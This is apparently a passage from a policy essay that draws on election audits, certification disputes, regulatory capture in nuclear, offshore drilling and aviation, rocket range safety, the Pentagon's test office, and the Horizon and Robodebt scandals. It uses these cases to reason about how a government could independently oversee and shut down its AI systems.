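The number of ballots to check depends on the margin and hardly at all on how many people voted, so auditing a large state can take as little work as auditing a county. Close contests take more work, particularly without a record of each ballot. An audit also depends on the integrity of the paper ballots. If somebody replaces the ballots in a box before the count, the audit will confirm the count of the forged ballots. Nor can an audit determine whether the people who voted were eligible.

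It also matters which contests officials audit. After the November 2026 elections, Colorado's counties compared randomly selected ballots with the machines' records before certifying the results. Robinson (2026), in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*, quotes the Boulder County Republican Party's objection that the audit covered only races with wide margins. If so, the audit gave much weaker evidence about the close races, although the same machines counted both.

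### Officials with a stake in the result

Many of the officials who oversee American elections also run in them. In most states the chief election official is the secretary of state, who is often elected as a party's candidate. *Democrats dominated elections for the offices that will oversee the 2028 election* (Rakich, 2026) reports that Democrats took over the top election offices in at least five more states in November 2026.

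Some officials have a personal as well as a partisan interest in the elections they run. Brian Kemp was Georgia's secretary of state during the 2018 election in which he narrowly won the governorship. Amanda Gonzalez, the clerk of Jefferson County, Colorado, won the state's top election office in 2026 while her office was counting the county's votes. Clint Curtis, the registrar of voters in Shasta County, California, ran the June 2026 primary in which he lost his bid for re-election. He certified the results but then tried to delay the county board's final declaration while officials looked into his suspicions about ballots. *How rogue counties could help Trump and throw the midterms into chaos* (Rivas, 2026) reports that he later accepted that his suspicions gave no legal ground for refusing.

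*How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?* (Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson, 2024) found that, despite this obvious conflict of interest, turnout, election policies and the parties' results were similar under Democratic and Republican clerks. The study used nearly 5,900 elections for local clerks to compare counties where a Democrat had barely won the office with counties where a Republican had. Such counties are alike on average in most other respects, so a later difference in results would probably come from the clerk.

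The hope of re-election did not seem to be the main restraint on clerks. Ferrer and colleagues suggest that clerks of both parties agree on policy more than the public does, and that the policies they control may have only modest effects. They cannot rule out a small advantage that would decide a very close race. The study covers local clerks, and its results may not hold for secretaries of state, who have wider powers. Still, it is good evidence that a conflict of interest does less damage when detailed rules limit an official's choices and rivals can inspect the work. The builder of an AI system usually has more freedom and less oversight than a clerk.

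### The breach in Mesa County

Even if election officials follow the rules on average, a single official can still break them. In May 2021 Tina Peters, the Republican clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, let an outsider into a secure room while state staff and the vendor updated the county's voting software. The man used a badge issued in someone else's name, and the security cameras had been turned off at the request of Peters's office. Passwords and copies of the election server's hard drive later appeared online. The secretary of state barred the county from using the equipment, and the county had to replace it. In 2024 a jury convicted Peters on seven counts, and a judge sentenced her to nine years.

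Peters operated the machines but did not build them, and her right of access made the breach possible. Her case makes California's decision to treat insiders as a serious threat look more reasonable than it did to the counties in 2007.

Election offices guard against such breaches by requiring two people for sensitive work. The conditions for InkaVote called for at least two officials or poll workers to perform or watch steps such as sealing equipment, testing it and printing results. But such a rule offers little protection if both people report to the official who wants to break it. Peters could arrange for the badge and the cameras because her subordinates controlled them. Two engineers at one AI vendor, or two managers under the minister who promised a system, are in the same position as her staff.

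Bipartisan teams are a stronger form of separation because each member has a reason to expose misconduct by the other's side. Colorado uses them to read ballots in its audits, and it also divides access to voting machines. When the secretary of state's office accidentally published some machine passwords in 2024, it said that each component required two passwords, held by different parties, and could be reached only in person. Nobody could therefore alter a machine with the published passwords alone.

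### When officials refuse to certify

After the votes are counted, a county canvassing board totals and checks the returns, then certifies the result. If it refuses, the county's votes cannot be sent on to the state. A refusal without good grounds resembles a wrongful shutdown of a government AI system, because it blocks a lawful process that voters and candidates depend on.

On June 13, 2022, the three commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary. The county clerk had found no discrepancies and recommended approval. The commissioners identified no fault in the returns either, but they distrusted the voting machines. The clerk had told them the machines could not connect to the internet, but one commissioner, Couy Griffin, told NM Political Report that they wanted an outside expert to check.

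The state could not confirm nominations in statewide and multi-county races without Otero's results. Gerald Matherly, one of the three commissioners, had won his own primary by 32 points and was among the candidates left waiting. The New Mexico Secretary of State's *Emergency Verified Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022) asked the state's Supreme Court to order the board to act. It argued that the board's only discretion was to summon precinct officials to correct errors in the returns, and that candidates who doubted a result could seek a recount or contest it in court. The court ordered certification two days after the refusal. The commissioners voted 2 to 1 to comply, according to Democracy Docket's *New Mexico Otero County Certification Challenge*.

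Julie Adams, a Republican member of the election board in Fulton County, Georgia, voted against certifying one primary in 2024 and abstained on another, saying that she had not received the documents she needed. She then asked a court to declare that board members could use their own judgment. The Superior Court of Fulton County's *Final Order* held that no member may "refuse to certify or abstain from certifying election results under any circumstance". A member who suspects fraud must still certify the votes, correct any addition errors and report the suspicion to a prosecutor.

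In *Adams v. Fulton County et al* (2025), decided in July, the Court of Appeals of Georgia upheld the duty to certify election results. It sent back the part of the lower court's ruling on access to documents, which it thought might allow too much access. Georgia law lets board members examine a precinct's records when the precinct reports more votes than voters or ballots, but it doesn't give them a general right to search.

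Courts require officials to sign even a result they suspect is fraudulent, on the grounds that certification confirms the arithmetic, while investigators and judges, who can demand evidence and hear both sides, deal with fraud. David Brown, a Republican who declined to certify in Boulder County in 2026, put the objection well: a signature implies confidence, but the board has no power to check software, network security or the custody of ballots. He did not claim to have proof of any weakness (Hausmann, 2026, *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP*). The courts' reasoning is persuasive only as long as investigations and court cases are available and fast enough.

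Refusals continued through the elections of November 2026 without changing a result. Republican board members in six Colorado counties declined to sign, but they could not block certification because it requires only a majority of the board. In El Paso County, the board consists of the clerk and one representative of each major party, so any two members can act. The secretary of state certified the statewide results on November 27. Raw Story's *Texas GOP crashes and burns as Trump-appointed judge tosses Hail Mary election* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by the Potter County Republican Party, which had sought to stop the state from certifying without a statewide hand count.

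Even when a refusal to certify fails, it forces emergency lawsuits, uses up time before fixed deadlines and encourages doubts about honest results. Officials may also refuse again. Vickie Marquardt, who refused in Otero County in 2022 and later gave way, told an interviewer in 2026 that she would do it again if she felt strongly about it.

### What carries over to government AI

Election law suggests that an agency can keep the builder out of the final decision without losing the builder's help. Vendors in California handed over code and equipment because they would otherwise have lost the market. A contract for an AI system could likewise make continued use depend on cooperation, so that a vendor could not keep a faulty system in use by withholding logs.

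Risk-limiting audits also offer a better rule for uncertain evidence. An agency could require evidence that fewer than 10% of a system's refusals are wrong, instead of suspending the system only once a sample proves that more than 10% are. If reviewers found no errors in 22 randomly chosen refusals, they could rule out an error rate of 10% or more at the same 10% risk limit. If they found errors, they would have to review more refusals, and the agency would suspend the system if they could not rule out that error rate by a set date.

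The comparison with elections is weaker in how it defines an error, because a mark on a ballot usually has one correct reading and a medical decision may not. But a benefits agency can call the applicant, ask for missing records and correct a wrong decision, while ballot secrecy prevents an election auditor from tracing a ballot to the voter.

Elections also have fixed dates, so officials can test machines for months beforehand, and California could give counties half a year to change equipment. An AI system that handles claims every day has no such quiet period, so its overseer needs a way to suspend it within hours and a fallback that is ready all year. Election officials have a duty to certify results because somebody must take office by a certain day. No similar deadline requires an agency to restart a suspended AI system, so the official responsible for restarting it should be free to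 refuse. An official who only confirms that a shutdown took place should not be free to withhold that confirmation.

The rivalry between political parties is the hardest part of election administration to copy. Each party wants to catch the other cheating and can supply observers in almost every county. A vendor and an agency that both want savings face no comparable opponent, and the people whose claims the system refuses are scattered and often ill or poor. Legal-aid groups or patients' organisations could fill some of that role if the agency gave them seats on review teams and access to the sampled cases. Like the parties, these groups would have their own interests, so they would be more useful with one of three votes than with a veto.

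## Independence and capture in safety regulation

Safety regulators can ground an aircraft, close a reactor or halt drilling, which is the kind of authority a government might give an overseer of its AI systems. These regulators are formally independent of the companies they regulate, but they may learn about a machine mainly from the company that built it, recruit from the same small group of engineers and answer to a minister who wants the industry to grow. Where this is the case, taking the shutdown decision away from the builder may change little.

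### How an overseer comes to depend on the builder

A company can begin to capture its overseer without bribery if the overseer sees only the test results the company chooses to send.

Capture can also happen through officials' careers, since the hope of a later job can keep an official silent, as Laffont and Tirole noted. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, given to Congress, describes two former directors of the US agency that regulated offshore drilling who went on to lead the industry's trade association, one of them about 14 months after leaving office. But the "revolving door" between government and industry can also make officials stricter. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews theories of both kinds, including some in which officials work hard to show future employers how well they know the field.

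Whoever controls an overseer's budget can punish it for being strict. A law may also require one agency to both promote and police an industry. The agency's officials must then weigh safety against growth even when no company pressures them.

Governments have cut some of these links and left others in place:

| Case | What the government separated | What stayed shared |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power from 1975 | Regulation and promotion, in different agencies | Staff and attitudes from the old agency |
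| Japanese nuclear power before 2011 | The regulator and the power companies | A ministry that also promoted nuclear power |
| US offshore drilling before 2010 | Revenue collection, in its own division | One division that leased the seabed and enforced safety |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Final approval, which the regulator kept | Boeing employees who did much of the checking |
| US rocket launches | The power to destroy a rocket | A commander responsible for launches and public safety |
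| Pentagon weapons testing | The test office and the weapons programmes | One secretary of defense in charge of both |

### Two nuclear regulators

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The AEC had to protect the public without requirements so strict that they held back a new industry, a goal that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes as difficult to achieve. The AEC first tried to separate the two jobs internally. It put them under different managers in 1961 and moved the regulators to another site in 1963, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners.

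In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission itself asked for a law to separate its regulatory and development work. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The act gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the department.

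The NRC (2014) credits the split with making nuclear oversight credible, though an agency is not the best judge of its own independence. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work. Officials' habits and professional friendships take longer to change than their legal duty to promote an industry.

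Japan had not separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion when a tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011, and three reactors melted down. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A second body outside the ministry, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check NISA's work.

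Japan's parliament appointed the ten-member Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission concluded that the relationship between NISA, the nuclear regulator, and TEPCO, the plant's operator, amounted to "regulatory capture". The commission found that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) quotes the commission as saying that the regulators had either deliberately postponed safety measures or put their own organisations' interests before public safety.

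The Nuclear Safety Commission did not correct NISA's mistakes. Years earlier, it had told the power companies they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification. A second overseer adds little protection if it relies on the same companies as the first for its reasoning.

Ten years after the accident, a follow-up inquiry by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) described another weakness, which it called "homework style" regulation. The regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. The inquiry contrasted this with the American approach, in which the regulator sets an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and the company chooses how to meet it. That approach demands more skill from the regulator, who must judge whether the company's method will work.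 An AI vendor could similarly complete every item on a checklist while its system kept refusing benefits to eligible people.

Japan replaced NISA in 2012 with a new regulator outside the economy ministry.

### Offshore drilling splits and reunites

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, approved drilling plans and inspected the rigs.

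The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Barack Obama, traced the immediate causes of the spill to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. It also found that demand for lease revenue and pressure for faster permits had pushed the MMS towards promoting drilling at the expense of safety. The MMS was also short of money and experts. According to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the agency stayed small and struggled to recruit engineers while the number of rigs in the Gulf grew dramatically.

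The MMS did not always do what the industry wanted. Under several presidents it tried to make companies adopt a documented safety management system, but the industry resisted, and the rule came only in September 2010. The MMS also proposed wider reporting of accidents, then dropped the plan when the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost too much. As a result, no law required companies to report near misses. US offshore drilling had the highest reported death rate among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, so companies probably did not report many injuries. The industry defeated the reporting plan partly by appealing to officials who could overrule the regulator.

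A poorly informed regulator may also shut down more than necessary. After the spill, the government suspended all deepwater drilling, including on rigs uninvolved in the accident. Rig workers told the National Commission of mounting bills and threatened foreclosures. The suspension may have been sensible while nobody knew whether other wells had the same weaknesses, but with better inspection records, the government might have been able to suspend drilling on fewer rigs.

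Shortly after the explosion, the Department of the Interior announced that it would divide the agency's work among three offices. The National Commission's chairmen objected that the new offices would still report to the same senior official (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*). The Commission wanted an independent safety agency within the department. By late 2011 leasing, safety and revenue collection each had its own office, but all were still under the Secretary of the Interior.

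Interior Secretary Doug Burgum reversed part of the split on July 10, 2026. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, puts leasing and safety back together in one bureau but keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The new bureau therefore has much the same combination of duties as the offshore division of the old MMS. Burgum's stated reasons are that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that the stricter safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. He also wants the merger to advance the administration's "energy dominance" policy.

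The order states that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' failures, not the way the MMS was organised. The National Commission did find this, but it also concluded that the agency's mixed duties had weakened it. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators of the disaster have warned that the merger could harm safety. It is too early to know whether they are right.

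Research by Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of regulation, gives Burgum some support. The National Commission and the then Interior Secretary blamed the MMS's conflicting missions, but Carrigan pointed out that most of the agency's notorious misconduct occurred in its revenue division, which was already separate from the safety regulators. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises his argument. Carrigan found that US agencies with both regulatory and other duties perform worse on average. But he doubted that splitting them would prevent another spill, because their tasks are often connected and are harder to coordinate across separate agencies.

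### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design sold for use in the United States, but it may delegate some of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. These employees examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, while the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions. The FAA delegates because it could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and because the manufacturer's engineers know the airliner best.

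A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020)). In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused MCAS, a new flight-control system, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Democratic majority on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and called the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test and, according to Business Jet Traveler, no rule required it to.

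The employees with delegated authority did not fill this gap. One of them raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016, but nobody passed it to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", a finding quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

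The FAA missed a chance to ground the Boeing 737 MAX between its two fatal crashes. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. Because the FAA had the authority and a strong reason to ground the aircraft earlier, a lack of information does not fully explain the delay.

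The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, said the certification system was not broken but could improve, according to Good Morning America. He had a point, since US airlines had very few fatal accidents in the previous decade, when the FAA relied heavily on delegation. But a certification process that works well for familiar parts may fail when a manufacturer has a commercial reason to present a new system as a minor change.

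In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. Under the new law, the FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, manufacturers must disclose more safety-critical information, and managers who interfere with the employees' work face penalties. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

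An agency that asked an AI vendor's engineers to watch for faults on its behalf would face the same problem. It could require the engineers to send every serious warning to the agency and their own managers at the same time, so no manager could hold it back.

### How much of this was capture?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture too readily. They define it as a process in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

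- Give an account of the public interest that others could challenge.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry meant to cause the change, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Proving capture requires more than showing that a company had a motive or benefited from a decision. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the federal commission that regulated railways, predicting that the commission would increasingly see things as the railways did. Carpenter and Moss point out that this letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, contains only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter.

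Few cases could pass their test. They suggest that US airline regulation before the 1980s comes closest, but find the evidence incomplete even there. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. The oil industry's campaign against MMS safety rules meets the test's requirement of deliberate action, but a shortage of engineers could explain some of the agency's failures without it.

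The strict test makes sense for a scholar who wants to accuse an industry or a politician who wants to abolish a regulator. Someone designing an overseer can act on weaker evidence. An overseer that depends on the vendor for all its data may miss a dangerous fault even if the vendor doesn't intend to mislead it. Intent still affects the choice of remedy, because penalties may deter deliberate concealment but won't help an overseer with too few engineers.

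Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. They expect weak capture to be fairly common, and they write in their concluding chapter that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses. Evidence that builders have some influence over an overseer is therefore a poor argument for returning the shutdown decision to the builder, because the overseer may still stop dangerous systems more often than the builder would.

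Capture can lead an overseer to miss a necessary shutdown or to order an unnecessary one. Corrosive capture, as Carpenter and Moss call it, weakens rules and enforcement, so it tends to cause missed shutdowns. In the older theory of capture, established companies use regulation to keep competitors out. An AI vendor with that kind of influence could press an overseer to suspend a rival's harmless system.

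### Who may destroy a rocket

Rocket launches have a much simpler system of independent shutdown. A large rocket that veers off course can hit a town within minutes, so rockets launched from the main US ranges carry a flight termination system that can destroy them in the air. Under the traditional arrangement, a Mission Flight Control Officer at the launch range decides whether to use it. The procedure has five steps:

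1. Before the launch, safety analysts mark the areas that debris must not reach. They then set destruct lines that leave a margin before those areas.
2. During the flight, the range tracks the rocket with at least two independent sources of data.
3. A computer keeps recalculating the impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment.
4. If valid data show that the impact point will cross a destruct line, the officer may end the flight.
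5. The officer sends a radio command that sets off charges on the rocket and breaks it up.

NASA's *Range Safety Software IV&V* (2010) defines the lines a rocket must not cross and the range safety officer's authority to destroy it. The company or agency that owns the rocket does not make that decision. Its team may have worked on the mission for years and would be tempted to wait a few more seconds in the hope that the rocket recovered, while people on the ground bore the risk. The officer has much less invested in the mission and needs to know only where the rocket would land, not what went wrong with the engines.

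The duties are also divided within the military. According to doc.surf's *Range safety*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, the officer belongs to the range's operations staff and represents its commander, while the safety analysts prepare the displays that guide the decision. Some conflict of interest remains, since the commander wants launches to succeed and to happen more often. But the destruct lines are fixed before anyone knows how the flight will go, so that pressure has little room to affect the decision.

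A National Academies study found that a complete failure of a termination system was extremely rare. It also found that many destruct commands were unnecessary because the rocket had broken up before the officer could react. The equipment has therefore been very reliable, but this record doesn't show how often an officer would have made the right decision in a slower emergency.

### Moving the decision on board

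SpaceX began replacing the officer's command with an onboard computer in 2017 (Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*). NASA helped develop a similar unit, which compares data from several sensors with limits set for each mission and ends the flight if the rocket has a problem it cannot correct (Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*).

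The older method of launch safety needed a room full of people, including one who "would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket," said Colonel Pat Youngson, the safety chief at Cape Canaveral (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*). The military expected to free 13 people for other work once every launch company had an automatic system. Automatic systems also let the range prepare for the next launch sooner.

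Automation moves the important human decision to before launch, when the government approves the limits and the equipment. A launch company can supply the computer that destroys its own rocket without deciding when the computer acts. But people on the ground may be unable to correct a mistake in the limits or the software during the flight, so independent testing beforehand matters more.

The first test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, showed that a correct decision to stop a system does not guarantee that it stops. Aerospace America reports that the onboard system automatically issued a destruct command. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said afterwards that the rocket's tanks took about 40 seconds to rupture, much longer than expected. A government that automates the shutdown of an AI system would need to test both that the software sends the order and that the cut-off stops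 every case.

A fixed limit on wrongful refusals in a benefits system could likewise rest on two sources of data, appeals and the overseer's own sample of cases. But a single number measures the danger of a wayward rocket much better than it measures unfair treatment by a benefits system. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since destroying a sound rocket wastes an expensive vehicle but does not usually cut off a service that thousands of people depend on. Crossing the limit might therefore send refusals to human reviewers automatically, while a complete shutdown would still require a person's decision.

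### The Pentagon's independent test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to have someone outside the weapons programmes check whether new weapons worked in realistic conditions. The armed services run the tests, and DOT&E approves the plans and judges the results. DOT&E cannot cancel a weapon, but a major programme may not move to full production until Congress has received the director's report. This makes it hard for the services to hide a bad result.

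On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites a review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he projected savings of $300 million a year and ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

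GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the following figures:

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

Military Times gives a higher original number of civilian posts, 126. By GAO's figures, the office had about three programmes per post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026, even though it had shortened its list of programmes by a third. GAO mentions several reasons for the shorter list, so the cuts may not fully explain it.

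Staff who assess the weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A break in a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes, and staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid required tests. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, and it found that some of the changes had streamlined the office's work.

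Because Hegseth controlled the office's staff, he could weaken it without abolishing it or overruling any of its reports. The office kept its legal duties throughout. A law that created an AI overseer inside a government department could protect against this by guaranteeing the overseer access to data and letting it set its own staffing needs. GAO raised a similar question for Congress about whether the test office had enough authority over its staffing.

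### What distance from the builder costs

An overseer that avoids all contact with builders may be honest but know too little to do its job. *Structured to Fail?* describes a debate about whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should keep supervising banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Its defenders said that close contact with banks gave it valuable data and helped it decide when to lend to those in trouble. Its critics replied that several large banks had failed under its supervision. Both could be right, because close contact can make a supervisor better informed but also more sympathetic to those it supervises. *Structured to Fail?*, which also covers the MMS, concludes that combining regulation with other duties can sometimes be better than separating them (Carrigan).

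The cases suggest that an overseer can have both expertise and independence, or neither. The MMS was close to the oil industry and still lacked experts, while the Pentagon's test office had experts until the government removed many of their posts. Rocket ranges partly avoid the need for expertise by using a rule that an outsider can apply without understanding the engine. No such rule covers everything that can go wrong with an AI system, so its overseer will need engineers who can question the builder's account.

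Since the late 1970s, the NRC has partly addressed this problem by stationing its own inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can watch the work and talk to staff without waiting for the company's reports. It limits how long they may stay at one plant so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect. An AI overseer could place a few of its engineers with a major vendor on similar terms, with direct access to the system's logs, but it would have to pay them enough to resist the vendor's job offers.

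## What owners and developers did when their own systems went wrong

Two automated government systems, Horizon in Britain and Robodebt in Australia, ran for years without resident inspectors. Both produced false debts, and both kept running after insiders knew of serious problems or had good reason to suspect them. Neither was AI in the modern sense. Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt applied a fixed formula to tax records. But the reasons they kept running had little to do with the technology, and public inquiries have since established much of who knew what.

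### Horizon: the supplier's faults and the owner's prosecutions

The British state owns the Post Office, and self-employed managers called subpostmasters run most of its branches. The technology company Fujitsu built Horizon and supplied it to the Post Office. If Horizon showed that a branch held less cash than it should, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Southern Riverina News reports that the Post Office pursued branch managers this way from about 2000 to 2013, and that about 1,000 of them were convicted.

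A simple fault could create a false shortfall. In 2015, Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, which made a branch look £24,000 short.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that Horizon Online, the version introduced in 2010, sometimes showed false gains and losses. Senior people at the Post Office also knew, or should have known, that the earlier version could make such errors. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted subpostmasters, according to the findings quoted in The Independent. Fifty-nine victims contemplated suicide, and ten attempted it.

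The Post Office could have kept Horizon running for everyday business and still prevented most of the harm, by no longer treating its figures as proof of theft until somebody independent had checked them. Switching the system off would have been a poor remedy, because thousands of branches needed it to serve their customers. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions in England and Wales itself, so it needed nobody's permission to stop. But this also meant that the same organisation claimed to be the victim, gathered the evidence and decided whether to prosecute. The government, as the only shareholder, could have stepped in, but it got much of its information from the Post Office.

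Fujitsu had no authority over prosecutions but, as BTW Media points out, it controlled important technical evidence on which they depended. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the best such evidence was in Fujitsu's fault records. In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu could therefore alter the record and then vouch for it, the same combination that let Nick Leeson hide his losses at Barings.

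In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its cases had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office then largely stopped bringing prosecutions that relied on Horizon, but it did not show the advice to the people it had already prosecuted. The Court of Appeal did not quash the first large group of convictions until April 2021. Halting prosecutions does not help past defendants unless someone also reviews their cases.

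Fujitsu and the Post Office failed in different ways. Fujitsu supplied faulty software, and some of its staff knew about the faults. The Post Office ruined people by relying on figures it had reason to doubt. The prosecutions would have been much harder to win if Fujitsu had been more honest, and the faults would have been only an expensive nuisance if the Post Office had been more careful. The inquiry has not yet published its final judgement on Fujitsu. BTW Media reports that five volumes remained unpublished in July 2026, partly because people facing criticism have a right to respond first.

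Both organisations have also been slow to pay for the damage. By June 2026 victims had received about £1.6 billion in redress, mostly from public money. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that Fujitsu has yet to contribute, though the company has begun to lose government and private business. In the earlier model's terms, Fujitsu's expected share of the harm was probably tiny during the years when speaking up would have mattered most.

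### Robodebt: a legal question that officials avoided

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), rather than a private builder, devised and ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010. The Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme as used was neither accurate nor lawful.

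Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records show income for a whole year. Robodebt often wrongly divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job, correctly reported no income and received benefits. Their annual income was A$26,000, so averaging would make it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, and the government would demand some of the benefits back.

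Nobody needed access to source code to find this mistake, since anyone with an irregular job could have spotted it. Lawyers also warned about the scheme several times:

- In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", LSJ reports. An internal review later found no evidence that DSS had shared this advice with DHS before the launch.
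- In 2015 DHS asked for legal advice three times, but according to SBS it never asked directly whether averaging was lawful.
- In 2017, after a public outcry, the government did not consult outside lawyers. The New Daily (2023) reported that a government lawyer felt "pressure" to write heavily qualified advice, which officials then used to defend the scheme.
- In 2018 DSS received advice that would have been disastrous for the scheme, and left it in draft.
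- In March 2019 DHS received advice from a government solicitor that the scheme was probably unlawful. Madeleine Masterton had challenged her debt in court, and DHS dropped the debt, so no judge ruled on the method. The scheme continued for months, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

Commissioner Catherine Holmes noted that DHS, which had the controls, had sometimes asked for advice that mentioned data matching without getting any, while DSS had the advice and had not passed it on. Lawyers told the Royal Commission that leaving a damaging opinion in draft was a common practice. It let officials know about a danger without having to act on it. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that Holmes found the legal teams in both departments "compromised". These lawyers were the closest thing to an internal overseer,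 but they worked for the departments whose scheme they had to judge.

The government could have stopped this in-house scheme with a single order, yet it ran for more than four years. It ended through the courts, which could force the government to answer the question that officials had avoided. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's report, says that in November 2019 the government announced it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. Later that month, the government accepted that the debt of another recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful, in a case she had brought.

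About 450,000 people had received false demands. The government settled a class action with refunds, cancelled debts and compensation worth about A$1.8 billion, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers paid for this, and the people who kept the scheme going paid little of it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission (NACC, 2026). *Australian Robodebt coverup deepens* (Head, 2026), a hostile account on a socialist website, reports that the NACC cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who had proposed the scheme and later became prime minister.

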